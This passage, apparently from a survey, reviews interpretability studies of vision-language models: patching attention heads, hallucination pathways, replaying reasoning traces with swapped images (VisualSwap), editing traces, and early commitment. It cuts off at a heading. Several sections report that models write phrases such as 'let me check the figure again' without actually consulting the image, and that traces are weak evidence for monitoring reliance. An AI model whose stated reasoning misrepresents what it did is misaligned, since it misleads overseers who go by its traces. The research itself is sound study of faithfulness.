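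Two studies from 2026 searched for the individual attention heads that carry an object's location. The first, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, used 50 pairs of original and edited photographs. It patched the output of one head at a time from the model's run on the original photograph into its run on the edited one, at all prompt positions, and measured how well the model predicted the object's bounding box. It did the same for a yes-or-no question about whether the object was present.

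The few heads that mattered clustered in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5. Locating and recognising objects shared two of their ten strongest heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. The researchers conclude that the two tasks depend on largely distinct heads. This is less convincing when more heads are counted, because the tasks shared 20 of their 50 strongest heads in LLaVA-7B. Two random sets of 50 from that model's 1,024 heads would typically share only two or three.

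*Grounding Isn't Knowing* used the same approach to compare locating an object with judging its position relative to another. The two tasks shared two or three of their ten strongest heads, depending on the model, and between three and seven of their top 50. The overlap in the top 50 is close to chance. LLaVA-7B's result is hard to interpret because it scored only 24.8% on four-option questions about relations, so it was probably guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.1%, so its heads are much better evidence of how a model judges relations.

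One task can depend on another even when few heads rank highly for both. In the first study, switching off the heads that mattered most for recognising objects also badly damaged the model's ability to locate them. In the second, switching off the heads for locating objects damaged relation judgments. The dependent task may use the other's intermediate results.

Both studies also found heads with negative mediation fractions. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* switched these heads off in normal runs to test whether they work against the correct answer. Accuracy gradually declined instead of improving, which supports the idea that negative fractions come from a mismatch between the two runs.

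The second study also tested whether a relation judgment requires a precise location. When the researchers replaced the target object's image tokens with an average, Qwen's accuracy at drawing a box around the object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its relation accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. They conclude that a rough layout is enough. This is plausible, though a patch of average tokens may itself mark where the object was.

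### Noise-based patching across architectures

Liu and colleagues patched larger units, the attention or MLP output of a whole layer, to study why models report objects that aren't in the picture. They gave five models 1,000 questions from the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown. They compared each component's indirect effect between questions the model correctly answered "no" and questions it wrongly answered "yes". They called the components with reliably larger effects on correct answers a "visual grounding pathway", and those with larger effects on wrong answers a "hallucination pathway". Each model had between 26 and 48 such components. These pathways are sets of components, unlike the direct and text-mediated pathways, which are routes between tokens.

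Liu and colleagues describe the same broad layout in all five models, with hallucination components mostly in early layers and near the ends of the network, and grounding components in middle and late layers. But they infer this similarity from tests that found no significant difference between models, which is weak evidence for it. Layer-by-layer profiles had little in common, even between two InternVL models of different sizes.

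The components carried much of the same information. On average, the effect of restoring a whole pathway at once was only 32% of the summed sizes of its components' separate effects. A component can therefore appear important when restored alone even though others supply the same information.

Restoring the grounding components pushed the model towards the correct answer on questions it had originally answered correctly, and towards the wrong answer on those it had got wrong. Liu and colleagues take this reversal to mean that the components had come to carry the model's non-visual bias. But the procedure makes such a reversal likely anyway. When the normal run gave the wrong answer, restoring part of that run should tend to bring the wrong answer back. The researchers had also selected these components for having larger effects on correct answers.

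A stronger test was to weaken the hallucination components during normal runs. This reduced false reports of objects by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Weakening randomly chosen components did not help. The smallest reduction, in LLaVA, was from 5.0% to 3.0% on 400 questions, or eight answers at most. The same intervention reduced errors about relations between objects in three models, but mostly did not reduce errors about attributes such as colour. A component that contributes to one kind of visual error may therefore contribute little to another.

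### What a successful patch carries

Finding a state that changes the answer doesn't reveal what the state contains. In the counting example, it could hold the square's colour, its position or the finished count. Any of these could explain why a patch changes "two" to "one", but colour and position would be perception, while the count could include reasoning.

Gandikota and colleagues designed their experiment to separate such possibilities. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The model had to give the letter inside a named shape. The two runs differed in both image and question, so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter.

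For example, suppose the source run asks about the heart, which is in panel 4 of its image with the letter D, while the star is in panel 2. The target run asks about the star, which is in panel 1 of its own image with the letter T. Panels 2, 3 and 4 of the target image contain R, P and K, and its heart is in panel 3. After copying a state from the source run into the target run, the answer identifies what moved:

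| Answer | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|
| T | Nothing that affected the answer |
| D | The source run's finished answer |
| K | A location, "panel 4" |
| P | A request, "find the heart" |
| R | A layout, "the star is in panel 2" |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, copying the state of the colon just before the answer had almost no effect up to layer 20. Between layers 23 and 29, the model answered K, so the state held a location that the model then used to read a letter from the target image. From layer 30, it answered D in at least 95% of cases, because the state already held the letter. Recording only whether the answer changed would have missed that the same position held different information at different depths.

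The model computed the location earlier, at the word naming the shape. Copying the output of 16 heads at that word produced K in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Gandikota and colleagues selected the heads on one set of pairs and tested them on another 500, so the result doesn't come from fitting the selection to the test pairs. Copying the queries transferred the request and produced P in 81.0% of cases, while copying the image keys transferred the layout and produced R in 83.1%. Copying both produced K in 95.0%.

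Another 16 heads carried the location from the shape word to the colon. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. The text-mediated pathway carries the location, and the model then gets the letter directly from the image tokens, so one answer can depend on both pathways for different facts.

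When several panels contained the requested shape, the model also had to track which letters it had already listed. Copying the state of the comma after the first letter into a run that had not yet written anything made the model skip ahead in 91% of pairs at layer 20. The copied state recorded how far along the strip the list had reached, which is closer to planning than to recognising a shape or letter. The task had a simple layout and short answers, and questions that require several steps of inference may involve states that are harder to separate.

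### Changing a concept and testing the inference

A researcher can test whether a model's reasoning follows from what it has perceived by changing the perceived fact inside the model and asking a question that requires a further step. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and changed the internal representation of the country to Australia. They used a direct question about which country the flag represented and a one-hop question about that country's capital, which required the model to connect the country to another fact.

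They did not copy the whole hidden state, since this could transfer the answer along with the country. They first estimated, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in which changing a hidden state would most raise that word's score at the output. For each country, they selected a set of directions that together captured what was distinctive about its state. Canada's set included "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". They then replaced only the part of the state along the two countries' directions:

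$$h' = (I-P)\,h_{Canada} + P\,h_{Australia}$$

Here $P$ extracts the part along the chosen directions, and $I-P$ keeps the rest of the Canadian state.

Swapping only the directions for the two country names changed the direct answer to "Australia" but left the capital as "Ottawa". Replacing the part of the hidden state along 25 directions per country changed the capital to "Canberra" as well. Across pairs made from 50 flags, a set of five directions chosen this way changed nearly every capital, while about eight directions based on forms of the country's name changed fewer than half. The state the model used to find the capital apparently contained more about the country than its name.

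The direct question is a weak test because the intervention adds the direction for "Australia", which is itself the answer. The one-hop result is more informative, but the patch could still have carried the answer. Huang and Wang took the Australian states from a run that also asked for the capital, and patched in parts of them at every layer. By the last layers, those states already encoded "Canberra". Excluding the capital's name when choosing directions reduces this risk, but other directions could still carry some of the answer. Taking the Australian states from a run with an unrelated question would be a better test.

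Some results do suggest that the model inferred its answers from the changed country. When Huang and Wang changed Ireland to Tunisia, the capital became "Tunis" and the currency code changed from "EUR" to "TND", but the internet domain and calling code did not become Tunisia's. In a question with two further steps, they changed Denmark to Jamaica and asked for the code of an airport serving the capital. The model's answer changed from Copenhagen's "CPH" to "SIN" instead of Kingston's "KIN". A code that belongs to neither country is hard to explain as a copied answer, though the intervention may have disrupted the model's recall.

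Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needed the country information they had found. They ran each question once with the flag and once with a plain grey image, then swapped the country-related parts of the states between the two runs. With 35 directions, adding the flag's part to the grey run recovered about 85% of the capitals. But only 15% of cases also passed the reverse test, in which putting the grey run's part into the flag run made the answer wrong. The selected information was usually enough for the model to infer the capital, but the model could usually do so without it, probably because other parts of the state also identified the country. In the three model families they tested, larger models depended less on the selected part.

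## Replaying the same reasoning text with a different image

In a replay, the researcher gives the model a new image and forces it to begin its reply with the exact tokens of a trace it wrote for another image. In the running example, the trace for the original picture lists "a green circle, a yellow star and a green square", and the new image is the recoloured picture. If the model then answers "two", it has followed the text, whereas if it answers "one", it has used the new picture.

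Replaying the trace with its own image first is a useful check, because the model should then continue exactly as it did originally. Osaka and colleagues did this for 400 continuations, and all of them matched the originals.

### Three ways to replay a trace

The words are the same in every replay, but the methods differ in where the words' hidden states come from.

| Version | Image entries in the cache | Hidden states of the question and trace | What stays fixed | What the comparison measures |
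|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole context with the new image | From the new image | Computed with the new image | The words | Direct effect of the image, with the words as the mediator |
| Swap only the image's KV entries | From the new image | Kept from the run on the old image | The words and their hidden states | Effect of what later tokens read from the image themselves |
| Recompute under blocked access | From the original image | Computed while chosen tokens cannot attend to the image | The words and the image | What the chosen tokens contribute by reading the image |

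The first two versions are easy to confuse because both pair an old trace with a new image. Let $S(a, b)$ be the probability of "two" when the image entries come from image $a$ and the model computed the text's hidden states with image $b$. The trace is always the one for the original image $v$, and $v^*$ is the recoloured image. Then

$$S(v,v) - S(v^*,v^*) = \big[S(v,v) - S(v^*,v)\big] + \big[S(v^*,v) - S(v^*,v^*)\big]$$

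Full recomputation measures the left-hand side, which was 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 in the invented example. The first bracket is the effect of a KV swap. The second is the effect of what remains of the old image in the text's hidden states. If a KV swap lowered the probability to 0.86, it would account for 0.04 of the effect, and the remaining 0.06 would come from those hidden states.

A KV swap also creates a combination of states that no single image would produce. Full recomputation avoids this, although the text and the image still contradict each other.

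The software can also affect the result. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) compared two ways of giving Qwen3-VL-8B an additional picture partway through a task. Adding the picture in a new turn and recomputing the whole context raised accuracy by 15.8 to 19.8 percentage points compared with adding it to the existing cache. The cause of the gap is unknown. Recomputing should not have changed the earlier tokens' states, since those tokens cannot attend to a later picture. A researcher should therefore compare a recomputed run only with another recomputed run, and a swapped cache only with an unswapped cache that went through the same code. Even in the careful setup of Osaka and colleagues, continuing from a saved opening without any swap matched ordinary generation word for word in only 68 of 96 cases, though the final answer was the same in 93.

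### Scoring a fixed answer or letting the model continue

After replaying the trace, a researcher can feed in a fixed answer and record the probability of each word. This extends teacher forcing from the trace to the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies models that reason in hidden states instead of words, uses this method to keep random variation in sampled answers out of the comparison. The answer is the same in every run, so any difference in the probabilities comes from the intervention.

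The same method can show where in a trace the image matters. At each position $t$, the researcher compares the model's predictions for the next word $w$ under the two images, given the same earlier words $r_{<t}$:

$$D_t = \sum_w p(w \mid v, r_{<t}) \log \frac{p(w \mid v, r_{<t})}{p(w \mid v^*, r_{<t})}$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical. In the example, it should be large just before the square's colour, where one picture supports "green" and the other "yellow". It may be close to zero just before the count if the model works out the count from the reasoning text.

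*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) makes this kind of comparison in text models. It keeps a response fixed, adds a suggestion to the prompt, and studies how the suggestion changes the model's predictions, even when the response never mentions it. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) uses a version for images as a training signal. It rewards larger differences between the model's normal predictions and those from a pass that blocks its access to the image. That pass also blocks access to certain earlier words, which could otherwise carry visual evidence.

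Teacher forcing cannot show whether the model would have corrected itself, so the result holds only for the chosen text. The recoloured picture might have led the model to write "wait, the square is yellow", but forcing the next word of the old trace prevents this.

In free continuation, the researcher fixes the trace up to some point and lets the model write the rest. This allows the correction and is closer to how people use these models, but the image can now also affect the answer through the new text. If the fixed part of the trace is the mediator, the direct effect includes the image's effect through the later text.

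Free continuation also requires more runs when the model samples its words. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single continuation is not enough to establish what a piece of reasoning causes, and recommend sampling many from the same point. In their decision-making tasks, inserting text the model had not written had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among the model's own samples. A trace replayed with a new image is a borderline case, because the model wrote it but might never have written it for that image. The probability of the old trace under the new image measures how unusual the combination is, and is worth reporting.

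### VisualSwap

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model consults the image when it writes them. The paper's method, VisualSwap, replays a complete reasoning trace with a different image, adds a sentence of this kind, and lets the model continue. It recomputes the whole context, so no hidden state from the old image remains.

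The 800 image pairs come from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level questions. Annotators used an image generator to change a detail that determined the answer, such as making a 50° angle 60°, while keeping the resolution and the question the same. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

The baseline is the model's accuracy on the second image with no earlier trace. The table gives this baseline and the accuracy after replaying the trace for the first image, both in per cent:

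| Model | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 76.0 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 84.9 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 88.8 → 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 → 29.0 | 79.9 → 19.6 |

Thinking versions, trained to write long traces, lost much more accuracy than instruct versions. The difference was smaller for two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 21.8 and 29.3 points, compared with 19.3 for the original. Each model replayed its own trace, so thinking versions may have lost more because their traces stated more facts about the first image. Giving both versions the same trace would test this.

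Shi and colleagues say that larger models often do worse, but the table shows little sign that size hurt the three thinking versions of Qwen3-VL. Their accuracy after the swap is nearly the same at all three sizes, between 34.1% and 36.6%. The drop grows with size because the larger versions have higher accuracy before the swap.

The drop also grew as the researchers kept more of the trace. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the largest thinking model scored 67.5% with the first quarter of its trace and about 41% with the first three quarters. Adding the last quarter, which normally contains the conclusion, lowered the score by only about seven more points. So the model was probably not just copying a final answer, though it may have reached that answer earlier in the trace.

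The wording of the added sentence mattered little. The same model averaged 36.5% across ten paraphrases, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Swapping the image at a point where the model had written something like "wait" on its own gave 35.3%.

### What the drop measures

The fall from 88.8% to 34.1% does not measure how little the model uses the image, because both runs have the second image and only the trace differs. Let $v$ be the second image and $v^*$ the first, and count an answer as correct if it is right for the second. The drop is then

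$$Y(v, R(v)) - Y(v, R(v^*)) = 88.8 - 34.1 = 54.7$$

This is the total indirect effect, which here passes through the words of the trace. The natural direct effect is 34.1% minus the rate at which the model gives the second image's answer when given only the first. Shi and colleagues do not report this rate, but it is at most 15.6%, because the model answered 675 of the 800 questions correctly on the first image and the two images never share a correct answer.

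The direct effect is therefore between 18.5 and 34.1 points, or 25% to 38% of the total effect. The same calculation gives 69% to 76% for the instruct version. So the thinking model still used the new image on many questions, even after a full reasoning trace about the old one. These figures are approximate because only the replay included the sentence about checking. They also count the image's influence through the newly written text as direct.

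A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the model kept its old answer. After the swap, the thinking model got 447 of those 675 questions wrong, but the published counts don't show how many of these errors matched the first image's answer. The remaining 125 questions, which the model had answered incorrectly on the first image, are more informative. After the swap, it was still wrong on 80 and repeated the same error on 72 of those, which suggests that it usually stayed with its earlier reasoning.

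### How a user's instruction restores accuracy

Shi and colleagues next ended the model's reply after the old trace and added a new user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The largest thinking model's accuracy rose to 85.4%, only 3.4 points below the baseline. The second image and the old trace were unchanged, so the model could still use the image after a long trace.

They tested which part of the user's message made the difference. Accuracy was 37.9% with the markers for a new turn but no message. It was 47.8% when the model's own reply contained an alarming notice about a mismatched image and a required inspection. With a string of random characters, it was zero because the model stopped producing sensible text. Only a meaningful request in a separate turn restored most of the accuracy. A new turn may also lead the model to solve the problem again from the beginning rather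 than check one detail in the middle of a trace.

Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens during the continuation raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score from 36.6% to 54.8%. Limited attention to the image was therefore part of the cause, although a user's instruction raised the score more, to 67.5%.

Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, only in the version with a user's message, because the service does not let users insert text into the model's reply. Gemini scored 86.1%, close to its baseline of 88.5%. It remains unknown whether it would miss an image swap during its own reasoning.

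### Whether it is reasonable to trust the trace

One objection to VisualSwap is that it penalises a good strategy by changing the image while a model is answering, which does not normally happen. A model's description of an image is usually based on that image, so it may be sensible for the model to rely on the description instead of processing the image again.

However, the input doesn't show that the image was swapped. VisualSwap recomputes everything, so the model receives the second image and a trace that describes part of it wrongly. The input would be the same if the model had misread the second image from the start, which happens in ordinary use. VisualSwap therefore tests whether a model corrects a false description when it writes that it is checking the image.

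Whether to trust the description depends on how often the trace and a second look at the image are wrong. Suppose the trace misdescribes the relevant detail 5% of the time and a second look is wrong 10% of the time, independently. When only one of them is right, the trace is right 68% of the time, so following the text is the better policy. If a second look is wrong only 1% of the time, that figure falls to 16%. The high accuracy after a user's instruction suggests that a second look is quite reliable on these questions, which weakens the case for following the text.

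Misreading is an even weaker explanation when the two images are completely unrelated, because no plausible misreading would turn one into the other. In that test, the largest thinking model noticed the change in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% after a user's instruction. Another model judged from each response whether the thinking model had noticed, so cases where it noticed the mismatch without mentioning it could have counted as failures.

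Models also fail to notice changes to their reasoning traces when no image is involved. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the traces of four open-weight models on text problems. Without a warning that the trace might have been altered, the models detected changes no better than chance. With a warning they did only modestly better, and on two of the three benchmarks most results were indistinguishable from chance even when the second half of the trace was missing. The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's trace as in their own. Some of the failure in VisualSwap may therefore come from a general tendency to accept text already in the reply. But many of the edits to the text problems' traces left sound reasoning in place, whereas the traces in VisualSwap contradict the image.

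The objection limits what VisualSwap shows about ordinary answers. When the trace describes the image correctly, following it causes no error, so a large indirect effect doesn't indicate a fault. But a sentence such as "let me check the figure again" is still poor evidence that the model has checked it.

### The same words with different access to the image

VisualSwap keeps the words fixed but recomputes their hidden states. Osaka and colleagues tested whether those states matter by keeping the words and the image fixed and changing only whether the question's tokens could attend to the image.

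They used the two-step counting task with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 100 generated scenes, in which the first reply named only a quadrant. For each scene they saved the first 64 tokens of two reasoning responses to the second question. The model had written one with the question's access to the image allowed and the other with it blocked. They then replayed each opening under both conditions, recomputing the states of the question and the opening. From the 65th token onward the model continued freely, either with access to the image or with attention knockout. Losses are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

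| Question's access when the model wrote the opening | Question's access during replay | Accuracy without → with knockout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 87% → 81% | 6 [2, 11] |
| Allowed | Blocked | 80% → 66% | 14 [8, 21] |
| | *Difference between the losses* | | 8 [1, 15] |
| Blocked | Allowed | 83% → 67% | 16 [8, 25] |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% → 33% | 36 [26, 46] |
| | *Difference between the losses* | | 20 [9, 31] |

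With identical openings, the loss was larger when the question's tokens had no access to the image. The losses within each pair would have been the same if only the visible words mattered, so the model was apparently also using visual information in the hidden states of the question or the opening.

The first pair is better evidence than the second. The correct answers were split nearly equally among zero, one and two, so always giving the same answer would score about 33%. Both knockout scores in the first pair are well above that level, but the last condition fell to it, so its score could hardly have dropped further.

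The words in the openings probably matter too. When the question's access was allowed during replay, the loss was 6 points for openings from the allowed condition and 16 points for openings from the blocked condition. Some openings from the allowed condition already stated the colours needed for the count, but none from the blocked condition did. The two sets of openings also differ in other ways, so the contributions of words and hidden states cannot be added together.

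The experiment does not show whether the useful information was in the states of the question tokens or the opening tokens. Blocking the question's access changes both, because the opening tokens attend to the question. The image information stored during the first question also remained available in every condition. Osaka and colleagues have not shown the result in a second model.

### Swapping the image before and after the colours appear

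If the model does worse when its access to the image is blocked, it may have needed facts from the image, or the blocking may have disrupted it. Osaka and colleagues' KV swap can separate these explanations because the new image supports a particular wrong answer. They made two recoloured versions of each scene, called donors, one for each of the other possible counts. If the original count was two, one donor showed zero objects of the requested colour in the quadrant and the other showed one.

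They swapped in the donors at the same two stages as in their knockout experiment, before and after the model had written the colours it needed, and compared the stages on the same 79 responses. They measured how often the model gave the donor's count, then subtracted how often it did so without a swap, because the model sometimes gives that count by mistake.

Before the model wrote the colours, swapping in either donor image moved answers towards that donor's count. After the model wrote them, neither donor increased the number of answers matching its count. General disruption would not explain why the earlier shift depended on which donor was used. Swapping in an image in which an object outside the quadrant was recoloured lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 4.6.

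Swapping the image after the colours were written had no effect, which fits the idea that the words had replaced the image. But the swap also kept every text state computed from the original image, so the words "green square" and their hidden states both supported the old count. Recomputing the whole context with the donor image at the same point would show whether the words alone were enough. If the answer then changed, the retained states must have kept it from changing in the first swap.

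### Stated and unstated facts

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to separating facts the model has written from those it has only seen. Suppose an image contains a red mug and a clock, and an earlier reply mentions the red mug but not the clock. If the model later loses access to the image, the reply's text still contains the mug's colour. The reply's hidden states might also contain the time on the clock, because the model had access to the image while processing the text.

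The experiment varied three things, each with two settings, which gives a 2 × 2 × 2 design:

- **Statement:** whether the earlier reply stated the fact in question.
- **Access during the reply:** whether the model could read the image while processing that reply.
- **Access during the later question:** whether it could read the image when asked about the fact.

The replies had equal lengths, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recomputed each one under the relevant access condition. Two other models judged the facts before the researchers assigned the facts to conditions. The researchers measured the answer margin, which is how strongly Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct answer to a wrong one. A model may prefer a word merely because it has just appeared, so they used invented words unrelated to the image as a control.

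On 80 images held out from the test's development, removing access to the image during the later question lowered the margin by 1.778, so the questions required visual information. Without image access, stating the fact in the earlier reply raised the margin by 3.874. If the margin is a difference in natural log-probability, as Chen and colleagues' other measures are, this increase multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 48 for a one-token answer. Stating the fact also reduced the later benefit of image access by 2.215 (interval 1.853 to 2.579), with a reduction in 79 of the 80 images.

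Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing the image during the reply left information about unstated facts that could help later. The estimated effect was −0.177 (interval −0.321 to −0.035). Useful information would have produced a positive effect, so the reply's states did not reliably preserve the unstated facts. The same pattern appeared in Idefics3-8B.

This may seem to conflict with the fixed-opening experiment of Osaka and colleagues, in which identical words led to different losses, but the timing of the question could explain the difference. Osaka and colleagues varied image access while the model processed the question about the count, so its hidden states could encode image information relevant to that question. In the experiment on stated facts, the model processed the earlier reply before it received the question about the clock, so the question could not have led it to store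 the time at that stage. The models and measures also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the model's own descriptions. Facts in these descriptions raised the margin by 3.336 without the image and reduced the benefit of image access by 2.898. However, the model may have mentioned the facts that were easiest to see or guess, so comparing them with the omitted facts does not isolate the effect of writing a fact down. Both versions of the test also used teacher forcing, so they show only that a written fact makes the correct answer more probable in a fixed conversation. A model that writes freely might describe the image differently or give another answer.

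## Editing the reasoning while the image stays fixed

A researcher can also keep the image and change one fact in the trace, the reverse of what VisualSwap does. In the running example, the researcher changes "a green square" to "a yellow square" in the trace. The researcher must also remove any sentence that already gives the count, since the model could copy it. The model then answers from the edited text. If its answer changes from "two" to "one", it has followed the text rather than the picture.

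### Why the answer should move to a particular value

An edit can change an answer just by disrupting the model's processing. If the answer were then a random count from zero to three, it would differ from "two" 75% of the time but be "one" only 25% of the time. Checking for "one", the answer the edited text implies, is therefore a stricter test than checking for any change.

The method comes from work on text-only models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence of a trace, then let the original model write the rest of the trace and answer. They counted how often the answer changed. In one example, the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The edit turned 24% into 20%, and the model correctly worked out 6% from the altered figure. Since 6% was not among the options, the model chose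 4.67%. This counts as a change, although the edited reasoning does not imply 4.67%.

Some later tests also count any change in the answer as evidence of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a metric that replaces the whole trace with three dots and labels the trace faithful if the answer changes. This can show that the trace affected the answer, but not which fact in it did, because the dots don't imply any particular answer.

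### Editing one clinical detail

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter test to two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. In its method, CoT-Mediate, the model writes a short trace and an answer to a question about a radiology image. GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail in the trace, such as the size of a mass or the side of the body it is on, and states the answer a reader would give from the edited text alone. The researchers score the edit only if this answer differs from the model's answer with the unedited trace.

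The model receives the edited text in two ways. In the first, the text is in the user's message, labelled as evidence, with an instruction to rely only on that evidence. In the second, the text is the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model only has to add the answer. The faithfulness score is the share of answers that match the answer implied by the edited text. LLaVA-Med scored 33.3% when the text was evidence and 73.5% when it was part of the reply. MedGemma scored 55.9% and 61.6%, respectively.

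The main results come from closed questions, nearly all of which have only "yes" and "no" as answers. On such questions, any change is automatically a move to the implied answer, so the stricter test is no stricter than the weaker one. The controls have to rule out confusion instead. The table shows how often answers changed in each condition, in per cent:

| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
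|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased trace, as evidence | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Edited trace, as evidence | 36.3 | 55.9 |
| Edited trace, as evidence, with a grey image | 38.7 | 68.3 |
| Edited trace, as evidence, without the instruction to rely on it | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| Paraphrased trace, in the model's own reply | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Edited trace, in the model's own reply | 76.2 | 61.6 |

Paraphrasing the trace without changing any clinical fact rarely changed the answer, so new wording alone can't explain the effect of the edits.

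Replacing the image with a plain grey one made the models change their answers more often, by 2.4 points in LLaVA-Med and 12.4 in MedGemma. This suggests that the real image had kept the edited text from changing some answers. However, the researchers did not test the original trace with a grey image, so some of these answers might have changed without any edit.

Results also varied with the kind of detail edited. When the edit was in the model's own reply, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present but only 17.2% of edits to left or right. MedGemma followed 74.3% of the presence edits and 47.4% of the left-right edits. Bhowal and colleagues suggest that the models may represent left and right poorly. However, there were only 29 left-right edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. No radiologist checked the implied answers either, so some of the apparent failures could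 be errors by GPT-4o-mini.

### Deference to supplied text

A model that follows an edited trace may be using its own reasoning or deferring to whatever text it receives. If deference to text labelled as evidence explained the results, scores should be highest when the prompt presents the edit as evidence and tells the model to rely on it, but both models scored lower in that condition.

Without the instruction to rely on the evidence, MedGemma changed its answers 9.0 percentage points less often, while LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference. About a sixth of MedGemma's changes in the evidence condition therefore came from following the instruction. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that a score from text presented as evidence is a lower bound on how much the model uses its reasoning.

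They also kept the edited text the same and changed only its label. LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 34.3% of the time when the label was "Evidence", about 24% when it named either a senior radiologist or a medical student, and 16.0% when it was "Your own earlier finding". The rate was 73.5% when the same text was placed in LLaVA-Med's own reply, so labeling the text as the model's own had much less effect than putting it there. MedGemma's rates stayed between 42.5% and 46.9% for all four labels.

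The gap between the evidence and reply conditions does not isolate the effect of the text's position, because the rest of the prompt also changed. The user instructed the model to act as a radiologist and reason from the image in the reply condition, but to give a one-word answer based on the text in the evidence condition. A cleaner comparison would keep the instructions the same.

The higher score could also reflect a tendency to accept nearly anything already in the model's reply, as the VisualSwap results suggested. LLaVA-Med's traces averaged only 10.7 words, and one simply described the heart as enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing that sentence amounts to editing the answer. The 73.5% then shows only that the model stays consistent with its last sentence, not that it reasoned its way to the answer.

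### Whether the model would have written the edited text

In the running example, the model might never write "yellow square" for the original picture. Inserting a sentence with those words shows what the model does with it, but not whether the model would ordinarily write it. The edit measures an indirect effect of the image only if another image would have produced the same words, so a researcher can take the replacement sentence from the trace that the model writes for the recoloured picture. As in a replay, the probability of the edited words given the original image is worth reporting.

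An edit also doesn't show that the original fact came from the image. Suppose a model writes "the heart is normal in size" about a chest X-ray because most hearts are. Changing "normal" to "enlarged" could change the answer just as much as it would if the model had measured the heart. This is a real possibility for LLaVA-Med, which answered only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, not far above guessing. To find the source of the fact, the researcher has to change the image and see whether the sentence changes too.

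### Early commitment

When Bhowal and colleagues asked their questions with the image but no trace, only 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's differed from those given with the original trace as evidence. The edited traces changed three to seven times as many answers. The models could apparently reach most of their answers without the trace, but a contradictory trace could still change them.

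Truncation tests whether the model needs the text of its reasoning trace to reach its answer. The researcher cuts the trace off after each step and asks for an answer. If the answer is the same from an early step onward, the later steps did not change it, a pattern known as early commitment. Lanham and colleagues found that the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The trace did not have more influence on tasks where it improved accuracy more. On a set of logic questions, it had the second-largest influence on answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

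Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, truncated the reasoning traces of 18 Qwen and InternVL models while keeping the image available. They conclude that models tend to settle on an answer early and then reinforce it. In one geometry problem, two Qwen models treated a pair of opposite angles as neighbouring angles on a straight line, so both answered 130° instead of 50°. Neither went back to the diagram's layout in its later steps.

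Early commitment is much weaker in some models than in others. With no limit on trace length, the median correct answer was settled before the first step for Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct and for both the ordinary and thinking versions of InternVL3.5-8B. For Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, the median correct answer took six steps to settle.

The counts of right and wrong answers on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical problems with diagrams, show the same contrast. The table gives the number correct out of 436 before and after the trace:

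| Model and version of the problems | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, full text | 272 | 338 | 96 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, full text | 127 | 307 | 185 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, everything in the image | 153 | 252 | 146 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, everything in the image | 108 | 254 | 162 | 16 |

With four options, guessing would give about 109 correct answers. Before it wrote any of its trace, the thinking model scored close to that level on the image-only problems and not far above it on the others, so most of its correct answers depended on the trace. These scores may underestimate its ability at that point, since its training did not prepare it to answer without a trace. Even so, early commitment does not describe this model well.

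Truncating the reasoning shows when the answer settles, but not what determined it. An answer that settles early may still depend on the image, because the model could have interpreted the image correctly while processing the question, as in the direct answers that Osaka and colleagues studied.

### Latent tokens

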